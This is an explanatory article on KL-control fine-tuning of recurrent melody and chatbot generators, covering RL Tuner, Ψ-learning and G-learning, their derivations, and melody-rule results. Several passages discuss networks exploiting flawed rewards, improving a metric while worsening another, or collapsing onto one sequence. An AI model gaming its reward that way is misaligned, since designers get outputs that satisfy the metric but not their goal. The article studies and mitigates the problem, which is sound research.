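# KL-control fine-tuning of recurrent music and dialogue generators, 2016–2020

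## What went wrong with recurrent generators, and why was reinforcement learning tried on them?

KL-control fine-tuning is a method for adjusting a neural network that generates sequences, such as melodies or sentences. A designer writes a reward for a desired property of the output, then trains the network to increase that reward, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy trained only on data. Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed the method between 2016 and 2020, first on melodies and then on chatbots that converse about any topic. All their networks were recurrent, and the work began as a way to fix two faults common to recurrent generators of the time.

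### Learning to predict the next token

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time. A token is whatever unit the designer picks: a character, a word, a note. After each token the network updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which is its memory of the sequence so far, and from that vector it computes a score for every possible next token. A softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens which really came next in the data become more probable, which means minimising

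$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Training a network to predict the next token is usually called maximum-likelihood or cross-entropy training. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the network assigned the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it assigned a probability of 0.05.

Plain recurrent networks lose information after a few steps. The Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell with three gates, each a value between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) uses a version in which the cell follows $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$, where $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. An output gate controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. When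 $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell carries a value almost unchanged over many steps.

To generate, one draws a token at random from the network's probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats.

### Repetition and wandering

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an LSTM in this way on melodies from 30,000 songs. It chose among 38 tokens: 36 pitches, one event that ends a note and one that lets the current note or rest continue. On held-out songs it predicted the next event correctly 92% of the time. But when it generated 100,000 melodies of its own, 63.3% of the notes belonged to a stretch that repeated one note excessively, which Jaques et al. defined as more than four times in a row. They expected the same fault in text, and gave the example of a dialogue system that produces "How are you?"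 over and over.

The other fault was a lack of overall structure. Jaques and colleagues cited a sample of text from a network that Graves had trained on about 96 million bytes of Wikipedia. The network, which had seven LSTM layers and 21.3 million weights, spelled most words properly, closed its brackets and quotation marks, and put headings and lists in roughly the right order. But Graves acknowledged that the text made no sense "beyond the level of short phrases", and one paragraph moves from a rebellion to submarines to Tuscany to factories. In a blog post for Magenta, Google Brain's music project, Jaques wrote that melodies from an untuned network wander in the same way.

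A recurrent network can predict well but generate badly. Graves blamed this partly on short memory. If a network predicts from only the last few tokens, and those tokens were its own mistakes, it has little chance of recovering. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias". The network sees only true histories in training but its own output in use, so errors accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 survey of the field, repeats this diagnosis.

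Exposure bias probably isn't the full explanation, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) studied chatbots that answered almost anything with "I don't know". They attributed this to the training data, because such replies are frequent there and fit nearly every context. Training on that data therefore teaches a network to give these replies high probability.

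The maximum-likelihood loss scores each token given the true preceding tokens, so it doesn't measure whether a whole generated melody stays in key or a whole conversation progresses. These properties are easy to compute from a finished sequence, but they aren't differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can't use them directly. Reinforcement learning can use them because it only needs a score for the output.

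### States, actions and Q-values

For a melody, the state $s$ is the sequence so far, together with the LSTM's internal memory. The action $a$ is the next token. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that gives each possible next token its probability, and after each action the designer's program returns a reward $r(s,a)$. The aim is to maximise the discounted return

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'},$$

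where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. Jaques and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$. A penalty of 100 that lies four steps ahead then counts as 6.25 at the moment of choice, and a reward one bar ahead (sixteen steps) counts for about one part in 65,000. This is a short horizon for a method meant to fix wandering. The network can barely plan across a bar, although a reward can still depend on notes it has already played.

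The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from choosing token $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally from then on. By the Bellman equation, it equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value available in the next state $s'$. Once the Q-values are correct, the policy is to pick the token with the highest Q-value.

With long sequences nobody can tabulate every state, so deep Q-learning, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), uses a neural network with weights $\theta$ to estimate the Q-values. It minimises

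$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first two terms inside the bracket are the target and the third is the current estimate, so the loss is a squared prediction error. The subscript $\beta$ stands for the exploration policy used to gather the experience, such as one that usually picks the token with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks a random one.

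A target network and a replay memory keep the training stable. The training target is computed from Q-values, and if the network being trained supplied them, every update would also shift the target. A second copy of the network, the target network, therefore supplies them using its own weights $\theta^-$, which follow $\theta$ slowly; in the melody work they moved 1% of the way at each update. The replay memory stores past steps (state, action, reward, next state), and training draws random batches from it. Consecutive notes of a melody are too similar to be good training examples in a row, and mixing old and recent steps breaks up that correlation. Replay also lets the network learn more than once from a rare event, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes.

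### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s).$$

If a policy can only hold the current note or start a new one, and gives each option a probability of 0.5, its entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33, and if the policy always picks the same option, the entropy is zero.

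The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy lies from a second distribution $p$ over the same tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}.$$

Here $p$ is the pretrained prior, the fixed model that learned from data. Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.9 to holding the note and 0.1 to starting a new one, while the policy assigns 0.5 to each. The KL divergence of the policy from the prior is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or 0.51. It is zero only when the two agree, and it isn't symmetric, since swapping the prior and the policy gives 0.37.

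A policy that always starts a new note, which the prior does one time in ten, has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the prior, while a policy that always holds the current note has a divergence of only 0.11. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages tokens that are unlikely under the prior but barely discourages a policy from collapsing onto the prior's most likely token. The untuned melody network gave high probability to repeated notes, so such a penalty could not cure repetition without a reward that discouraged it.

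One can also split the divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log p(a|s) - H(\pi).$$

In the first example, that is 1.20 minus 0.69. A method that uses only the first term in effect rewards probable tokens. KL control, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty, uses both terms.

### Earlier attempts to tune with rewards

Ranzato and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning on text in 2015. They built on REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples a whole sentence, scores it, and raises the probability of the sampled words if the score beats a baseline or lowers it otherwise. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, a network that starts from random weights almost never samples a good sentence, and they never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts instead from a network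 that has finished maximum-likelihood training. At first, MIXER applies REINFORCE only to the last two or three words of each sentence and cross-entropy to the rest. It then extends REINFORCE backward a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

MIXER used the final test's metrics as its rewards. For translation this was BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a human reference, and MIXER raised it from 17.74 to 20.73. For summaries it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output recovers, which rose from 13.01 to 16.22. A side result more relevant to later work is that the summariser tuned for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the network with no reward tuning. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test will use. It is also a case where a network improved on its reward but got worse on another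 measure of the same task. Tuning for one metric didn't always hurt the other, since tuning for BLEU still improved ROUGE, to 15.1.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, replaced the single noisy score per sentence with a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of every candidate next word. The critic receives the correct translation during training. The generating network, the actor, again begins with maximum-likelihood training. On German–English translation, the method raised BLEU from 25.82 to 27.27 when the actor picked the most likely word at each step. But the actor's probabilities tended to saturate until it was nearly deterministic, and then the gradient vanished and learning stalled. Keeping a small maximum-likelihood term in the objective helped, and raised the score to 27.49.

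Unlike translation, conversation doesn't come with a reference answer for every input, so Li and colleagues had to invent their rewards. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and scored each turn with three rewards. The first favoured turns that were unlikely to draw any of eight listed dull replies. The second penalised a speaker for repeating the sense of its own previous turn. The third, with half the total weight, favoured replies that fitted the conversation so far, to rule out those that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent". It was the sum of the log-probability that a fixed, data-trained model gave to the reply and the log-probability of recovering the previous turn from the reply. The reward therefore already included a frozen model, some months before the melody work.

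The tuned system's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before going dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for the plain network and 3.40 for a stronger baseline. Judges preferred its whole conversations to the stronger baseline's in 72% of cases and the baseline's in 12%, but were almost evenly split on single replies (40% to 36%). The repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, and some dialogues still fell into a longer cycle of asking for a name and an age. Li and colleagues attributed this to the short conversation history their model used. They also acknowledged that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

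### The objection, and two motives

Jaques and colleagues objected that MIXER and the actor-critic method both assume a complete reward. They use maximum-likelihood training to find a good starting point, then optimize the reward. Overwriting what the network had learned does no harm if the reward captures everything that matters, but nobody has such a reward for music or conversation. A few composition rules capture very little of what makes a tune, and a network that keeps only those rules has lost most of what it learned from the songs.

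The objection applies well to MIXER, because its schedule removes cross-entropy altogether. It applies less fully to Bahdanau and colleagues, because their optional maximum-likelihood term keeps the data in use throughout training. Unlike a KL penalty, that term raises the probability of the reference translations and does not directly score how natural the network's own samples are. It also requires the data during tuning, whereas a penalty toward a frozen model requires only the model. The objection largely does not apply to the dialogue system of Li and colleagues, because its coherence reward serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty.

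Starting from a well-trained network protected Jaques and colleagues even less, because they chose Q-learning. Li and colleagues had rejected Q-learning because Q-values estimate future reward and can differ by orders of magnitude from the outputs of a maximum-likelihood network, which makes that network's weights a poor place to start. Jaques and colleagues copied the weights into their Q-network anyway, but they also kept a frozen copy of the original network to score each note during tuning. They called the method RL Tuner and gave two reasons for keeping the frozen copy.

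One motive was to improve the melodies while "maintaining good predictive properties learned from data". The other was for the network to remain creative "rather than learning a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards". The motives overlap, but they call for different evidence. One can check the first by measuring how probable the tuned network's melodies are under the frozen copy, and a version tuned on the music rules alone scored close to chance on that measure. The second is a prediction about how a network will respond to a flawed reward, and the flaws are easy to find. For example, one rule rewards any bar that contains three or more different notes, whichever notes they are.

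## What does KL control add to a reward for probable tokens?

The frozen copy in RL Tuner assigns every candidate note a log-probability, and the simplest way to use that number is to add it to the reward. In their 2016 draft, Jaques and colleagues trained a Q-network on the total

$$\log p(a|s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c},$$

where $r$ is the task reward, computed from rules of music theory, and $c$ is a constant called the temperature. A larger $c$ gives the prior more weight. They settled on $c = 0.5$, which doubles the task reward. They also trained two variants on the KL-control objective, which differs from this total by one term, the entropy of the policy. Without that term the ideal policy writes a single melody from any given opening. With it, the ideal policy writes many.

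### One best sequence

Q-learning aims for a policy that always picks the token with the highest Q-value. Adding $\log p(a|s)$ to the reward doesn't change this, so the ideal policy is still deterministic. Any variety in its output has to come from the opening notes, which were random in the draft's test melodies.

Without discounting, the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence $\tau$, so maximising the log-prior reward means finding the one sequence that maximises $p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}$.

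The most probable sequence can be very atypical. Suppose that at every step the prior repeats the last note with probability 0.7, moves by a small step with probability 0.2 and leaps with probability 0.1. Only 0.3% of sixteen-step bars sampled from this prior would consist entirely of repeats. But an all-repeat bar is still more probable than any other single bar, so a policy trained on $\log p$ alone would write only repeats, making the repetition fault worse.

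### The KL-control objective

KL control scores a policy by

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy generates the sequence $\tau$. In a melody, choosing a token fully determines the next state, so $q(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's token probabilities and $p(\tau)$ is the product of the prior's. The logarithm turns both products into sums:

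$$L = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \big[u_t - \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big],$$

where $u_t$ is the log-prior reward at step $t$, the log-probability of the chosen token under the prior plus its task reward divided by $c$. Only $-\log\pi$ is new, and its average over the policy's choices is the entropy.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar had already proved in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) that minimising the KL objective over deterministic policies is the same as ordinary control with $\log p$ added to the reward for each action. The log-prior reward is thus KL control restricted to deterministic policies.

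### Deriving the policy and its values

Start with the last token of a sequence, where nothing follows. Write $u(a) = r(s,a)/c + \log p(a|s)$. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,[\,u(a) - \log\pi(a)\,].$$

Let $Z = \sum_a e^{u(a)}$ and $\pi^*(a) = e^{u(a)}/Z$. Then $u(a) = \log\pi^*(a) + \log Z$, and substituting this gives

$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

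The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the best attainable score is $\log Z$.

For an earlier token, the choice also affects the value $V(s')$ of the state it leads to. Jaques and colleagues collected everything that depends on the choice into one function,

$$\Psi(s,a) = \log p(a|s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + V(s').$$

The same argument applies with $\Psi$ in place of $u$:

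$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\Psi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{\Psi(s,a)}.$$

The policy is a softmax over the $\Psi$-values, and the value of a state is their log-sum-exp. Multiplying the token probabilities back together gives the ideal distribution over whole sequences,

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c},$$

where $Z$ now sums over all sequences. KL control reproduces in full the distribution whose single peak the log-prior reward looks for. It also gives an exact meaning to keeping what the network learned from data, because two melodies with the same task reward keep the same odds that they had under the prior.

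Ψ-learning trains a network to satisfy the equation for $\Psi$. Its loss is the deep Q-learning loss with the log-prior reward, except that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(y - \Psi(s,a;\theta))^2\big], \qquad y = \log p(a|s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \gamma V(s'),$$

where the target network computes $V(s')$ as the log-sum-exp of its own $\Psi$-values.

G-learning follows from the substitution $\Psi(s,a) = \log p(a|s) + G(s,a)$. The $\log p(a|s)$ cancels from the target and the estimate, and the prior reappears inside the sum:

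$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\big(\tfrac{r(s,a)}{c} + \gamma\log\sum_{a'}p(a'|s')\,e^{G(s',a';\theta^-)} - G(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big],$$

with the policy $\pi(a|s) \propto p(a|s)\,e^{G(s,a)}$. With exact values the two algorithms give the same policy. A Ψ-network has to learn the prior's preferences along with the rewards, while a G-network learns only the correction and needs the frozen copy beside it whenever it generates.

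With neural networks, Ψ-learning and G-learning also start from different policies. Each tuned network starts with the prior's weights, so a softmax over its first outputs gives the prior. This is Ψ-learning's first policy. G-learning multiplies by the prior once more, so its first policy should be proportional to $p^2$. In the example, the probability of a repeat would start at 0.91 instead of 0.7.

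### The discount

The appendix of the 2016 draft derives both algorithms without a discount, and $\gamma$ appears only in the losses. The losses are still sound, but they are for a slightly different problem, in which task rewards and KL penalties both count for less the further ahead they are. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) state this discounted objective explicitly in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, the paper that introduced G-learning.

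With $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula for $q^*(\tau)$ no longer holds. Suppose two notes are equally likely under the prior, but only one leads to a guaranteed reward of $r/c = 2$ on the following note. The ideal policy favours that note by $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, without a discount, but by only 2.7 to 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$. When there is no task reward, the ideal policy equals the prior whatever the discount.

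### A worked example

Consider a single choice under the earlier prior (0.7 repeat, 0.2 step, 0.1 leap), with rewards of −2 for a repeat, 1 for a step and 0 for a leap. With $c = 1$, multiplying each prior probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.095, 0.544 and 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 0.738, gives a policy of about 0.13 repeat, 0.74 step and 0.14 leap.

This policy has an average task reward of 0.48 and a KL divergence from the prior of 0.78 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Its score is 0.48 − 0.78 = −0.30, which matches the derived value, $\log 0.738$. Staying with the prior would score −1.20. Always choosing the step would earn the full reward of 1, but with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, it would score −0.61.

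| Temperature $c$ | KL-control policy (repeat, step, leap) | KL from prior | Average task reward | Choice under the log-prior reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01, 0.93, 0.06 | 1.36 | 0.91 | always step |
| 1 | 0.13, 0.74, 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.48 | always step |
| 2 | 0.37, 0.48, 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.27 | always step |
| 4 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.76 | always repeat |

As $c$ rises, the KL-control policy moves smoothly back toward the prior. With the log-prior reward, the policy switches suddenly, at a temperature of about 2.4, from always stepping to always repeating, and neither behavior resembles the songs.

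The contrast depends partly on how one turns the values into a policy, though. With $c = 1$, the one-step values under the log-prior reward are −2.36, −0.61 and −2.30. For a single choice, training on this reward and then sampling from a softmax over the values gives the same policy as KL control, (0.13, 0.74, 0.14).

Over a sequence of choices, the methods differ in the value they pass back to the previous state. Q-learning passes back the maximum, −0.61, and Ψ-learning passes back the log-sum-exp, −0.30. The gap between these values always equals $-\log$ of the best token's softmax probability, so it is close to zero when one token dominates and reaches $\log 38$, about 3.6, when all 38 tokens of the melody network tie.

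Taking the maximum also favors states where the next token is predictable, which can encourage repetition. Suppose two states have no task reward ahead, and the prior gives one token a probability of 0.9 in the first but spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens in the second. The log-sum-exp is $\log 1 = 0$ in both states, so KL control values them equally. The maximum is −0.11 in the predictable state and −2.30 in the open one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, Q-learning then favors the predictable state unless the note that leads to the open one is more than three times as probable. For the untuned melody network, the predictable states included long repeated notes, so the log-prior reward pushed melodies toward them. In the experiments, a heavy penalty on repetition overrode this push, and listeners rated melodies from Q-learning and Ψ-learning about equally.

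### Where the pieces came from

Jaques and colleagues took the objective from control theory, where the prior had usually been something much plainer than a model of songs. Emanuel Todorov introduced the class of problems in the mid-2000s and called them linearly solvable. The name comes from the log-sum-exp. If $z(s) = e^{V(s)}$, the undiscounted value equation becomes

$$z(s) = \sum_a p(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/c}\,z(s'),$$

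which is linear in $z$, whereas the usual Bellman equation contains a maximum. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, describe solving such problems by finding the principal eigenvector of a matrix. RL Tuner can't use this shortcut. Nobody can list all possible melodies in a matrix, and a discount below 1 raises $z(s')$ to the power $\gamma$, which destroys the linearity.

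Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, studied the same class of problems but wrote the cost of an entire trajectory as one KL divergence. Their prior is the "free dynamics", which is how the system moves without control. The optimal behaviour is the free dynamics multiplied by the exponential of minus the state costs, then normalised. The optimal cost is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant.

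One of their examples shows the effect of temperature. Two hunters on a 5 × 5 grid can each catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, or catch a stag together for a reward of 10. Under the free dynamics, the hunters move at random. At a temperature of 10, each hunter goes for a hare, and at 0.1 they cooperate to catch the stag. With more hunters on larger grids, the expected cost changed abruptly near a temperature of 1. So when many choices depend on each other, a small change in temperature can have a large effect even under KL control.

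Rawlik and colleagues pointed out that the formula gives an ideal distribution over trajectories, which the available actions may be unable to produce. For example, a controller can push a robot's arm but can't reduce the random noise that also moves it. This problem doesn't arise for a melody generator, which picks every token itself. It partly applies to a chatbot, because the other person writes half of the conversation. The token-by-token objective still makes sense for a chatbot, but the policy can only reweight its own replies.

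The original Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues used the KL term for a different purpose, to keep each update small. Their prior at each round is the policy from the previous round, so over many rounds the policy can move as far as the reward takes it. In the worked example, the step's probability is 0.74 after the first round, 0.93 after the second and above 0.99 by the fifth, when the songs would have no influence. In keeping with this purpose, their update rule subtracts the log-sum-exp of the current state's values, so the values of inferior actions fall without limit. Jaques and colleagues instead subtract the value of the chosen action. Rawlik and colleagues conjectured that their method converges to an optimal policy but had not yet proved it.

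Fox and colleagues developed G-learning to correct an error in Q-learning. When value estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to select an overestimate, which they compared to the winner's curse in auctions. If three actions are all worth 0 but are currently estimated at 1, 0 and −1, the maximum is 1, while the log-sum-exp with a uniform prior is 0.31. Their experiments used a uniform prior and steadily reduced the weight on the penalty as data accumulated, so G-learning turned into ordinary Q-learning. On an 8 × 8 grid with noisy costs, G-learning learned faster than both Q-learning and the original Ψ-learning. That comparison does not apply to melodies, where Jaques and colleagues used a modified Ψ-learning and G-learning did worse.

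Fox and colleagues allowed for an informed prior. For example, the prior can give a low probability to walking into a wall, which is usually but not always a mistake. They also warned that a wrong prior can slow learning, and advised choosing one that contains all the available knowledge "but nothing more". An LSTM trained on songs doesn't meet that standard, because its probabilities reflect the network's faults as well as the regularities of the music.

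Jaques and colleagues therefore made two changes by learning the prior from data and holding both it and the temperature fixed. The prior is part of the goal in RL Tuner, whereas in the work of Rawlik and of Fox it helps the learner reach a reward-maximising policy and then no longer has any influence.

### The Bayesian reading

The 2016 draft also derives the objective as a problem of inference. It introduces a variable $b$ that equals 1 if a sequence is good, with

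$$p(b=1\,|\,\tau) = e^{r(\tau)/c}.$$

Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of sequences that the prior would generate, given that they turn out good:

$$p(\tau\,|\,b=1) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}}{Z}.$$

This is the optimum of KL control, where the pretrained model acts as a statistical prior and the reward acts as evidence.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the definition of $b$ works only if rewards are never positive, but RL Tuner gives positive rewards for motifs, among other things. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every sequence's reward fixes this. The subtraction multiplies each $e^{r/c}$ by the same constant, which $Z$ absorbs, so $p(b=1|\tau)$ only needs to be proportional to $e^{r(\tau)/c}$.

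After this repair, one can reach the optimum without reinforcement learning. In the worked example, one would draw notes from the prior and keep every step, 37% of leaps and 5% of repeats. The kept notes are then about 13% repeats, 74% steps and 14% leaps. This method keeps about 27% of draws. If a bar were kept only when all sixteen of its notes were, about one bar in a billion would remain, which is a good reason to train a network to produce such bars directly.

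Training a policy $q$ to approximate such a distribution is called variational inference. For any $q$,

$$\log p(b=1) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(\tau)]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

and the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p(\tau|b=1)$. Raising the KL-control objective and closing that gap are the same operation.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that Bayesian inference is the right way to understand the method and that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for tuning language models. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring sequence, even if the reward is perfect. They called this distribution collapse and distinguished it from exploiting a flawed reward.

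This distinction complicates RL Tuner's second aim, which was to prevent simple compositions that exploit the rules. A network may settle on one composition because the rules are bad, or because maximising any reward favours a single best sequence. The cause can't be identified from repetitive output alone. Adding a log-prior reward doesn't remove the second cause, since the new optimum is also a single sequence. The entropy term in KL control does remove it, by rewarding the network for spreading probability across many sequences.

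Korbak and colleagues supported the claim that inference is the better frame with what they called a double dissociation. Reward maximisation without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward work about as well as KL control. They concluded that the divergence accounts for the success. The equivalence itself has a short proof and isn't in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still states the objective in the same form and treats the proof as a known result. Whether inference is the better description is more debatable. The inference view separates a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one, which is useful when a tuned network performs badly. But treating the reward as evidence in Bayes' rule doesn't improve the target, which will still favour the wrong melodies if the reward does.

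How much protection remains then depends on the temperature $c$. If a degenerate melody's reward exceeds an ordinary one's by $\Delta r$, its odds relative to the ordinary melody rise by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/c}$. The ordinary melody stays more likely only if the prior favors it by more than this factor. With $c = 0.5$, a reward difference of 5 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account gives little help in choosing such settings. They also said it did not yet explain why, in one large experiment on tuning language models, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the prior. The optimum may explain more of this pattern than they allowed. In the table above, the gain in average reward over the prior's −1.20, divided by the square root of the KL, stays between 1.81 and 1.90 at all four temperatures.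 However, the table compares finished policies at different temperatures, while the experiment followed a single training run.

A companion paper, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), compared KL control with methods that first write down a target distribution and then fit a network to it. KL control is also such a method, but its target can only take the form $p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/c}$. Some goals don't fit that form. For example, a designer may want half of all generated texts that mention a person to mention a woman, but no score for a single text can express a proportion.

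The methods also measure distance in opposite directions. KL control averages over the network's own output, so sequences that the network never produces add little to the loss. A network that reproduced half of the target perfectly and omitted the rest would have a divergence of only 0.69, but the divergence would be infinite if it were averaged over the target. A network that can't represent the target exactly may therefore lose much of its variety with only a small increase in the loss, even with the entropy term.

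All of these results describe the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian reading, says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the network has moved a set distance from the prior. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty increases the measured reward but not the reward designers care about.

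## Did the tuned melody networks obey the rules and keep what they had learned from songs?

Jaques and colleagues tested Q-learning with the log-prior reward, Ψ-learning and G-learning on the same task, composing single-line melodies that follow textbook rules. All three tuned networks (Q, Ψ and G below) almost stopped repeating notes excessively, and listeners preferred all three to the untuned network. The evidence that they kept what the untuned network had learned from songs is much weaker, because it comes mostly from a quantity that the tuning itself rewarded.

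The experiment appeared in several versions. A workshop at the NIPS 2016 conference accepted the first, and Magenta published Jaques's account of it that November. Jaques's project page at the MIT Media Lab, *Improving RNN Sequence Generation with RL*, lists a workshop paper at ICLR in Toulon in April 2017 and a full paper at ICML in Sydney that August. The full paper, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017), renamed the method and added an experiment on generating molecules. It also had two new authors, including Dzmitry Bahdanau, whose actor-critic method the 2016 draft had criticised for assuming a complete reward. The rule statistics for melodies stayed the same, apart from one possible change of sign.

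### From one network to three

The untuned network was small, with one LSTM layer of 100 cells. Jaques and colleagues trained it on the 30,000 songs as MIDI files, which store notes instead of sound. They ignored its errors on the first eight notes of each melody, since no network could predict those without context. On held-out songs, its log perplexity was 0.2536. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the true next token. If they used natural logarithms, $p$ was typically about 0.78.

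The encoding makes the network's 92% accuracy easier to reach than it sounds. Each token covers a sixteenth note, so a quarter note takes four tokens, one for the pitch and three that let it continue. Many of the network's correct predictions were probably that nothing new would happen.

Tuning began with three copies of this network: the Q-network, the target network and a frozen copy that Jaques and colleagues called the Reward RNN. At each step, the Q-network usually picked the token with the highest value and occasionally one at random. The Reward RNN received the same melody and gave $\log p(a|s)$ for the chosen token, while a program of music rules gave the task reward. Each update used 32 steps from the replay memory.

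Jaques and colleagues tuned the melody networks for 3,000,000 steps with a temperature of $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. They presented the results for $c = 0.5$ because they thought its melodies sounded best. They reported that their results also held at other temperatures, and when the network explored by sampling tokens in proportion to their exponentiated values.

### The rules and their rewards

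The rules come from Robert Gauldin's textbook *A Practical Approach to Eighteenth-Century Counterpoint*. Jaques and colleagues didn't claim that the rules were complete or even necessary for good music, which was their reason for keeping the influence of real songs. The paper's main text gives only two reward sizes: −100 each time a note repeats excessively, and 3 at the end of a melody for unique highest and lowest notes.

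Mira et al. (2023) describe the scoring in more detail in *Automated composition of Galician Xota*, where they reused the program to compose in the style of a folk dance from Galicia, Spain. The table combines their description with the original one.

| Rule | How the program scores it |
|---|---|
| Stay in key | Penalty for a note outside a preset key |
| Start and end on the tonic, the key's home note | Reward if the tonic is the very first or very last token |
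| Avoid excessive repetition | Penalty of 100 for a note past the limit, which is four in a row, six with rests or held notes between them, and eight with both |
| Prefer harmonious intervals | Rewards for intervals such as fifths and major thirds, penalties for awkward ones such as sevenths |
| Resolve large leaps | Reward if a similar leap back comes within six notes of a leap of a fifth or more; penalty for leaping twice in the same direction |
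| Have a unique highest and lowest note | Reward of 3 at the end of the melody |
| Avoid autocorrelation | Penalty if the melody correlates with itself above 0.15 at a lag of 1, 2 or 3 |
| Play motifs | Reward if eight successive tokens contain three or more different pitches |
| Repeat motifs | Reward if a motif exactly copies an earlier one |

Jaques and colleagues defined a motif as a bar with three or more different notes and measured autocorrelation lags in beats, whereas Mira et al. describe motifs spanning eight tokens (half a bar of sixteenth notes) and lags measured in tokens. Mira et al. also noticed that a melody receives no reward for opening with a rest followed by the tonic, and called this implementation inadequate.

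The penalty for repetition far outweighs anything the prior can contribute. Dividing the −100 penalty by $c = 0.5$ gives −200, so the ideal KL-control policy multiplies a note's odds by $e^{-200}$. The prior would have to favour a fifth repeat by about $10^{87}$ to one before the network played it. A fall in repetition therefore shows that the networks could learn a rule, but it is weak evidence of how they balanced rules against data when the two were closer in strength.

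### What changed over 100,000 melodies

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each network and counted how often they followed the rules.

| Measure | Untuned | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessively repeated stretch | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
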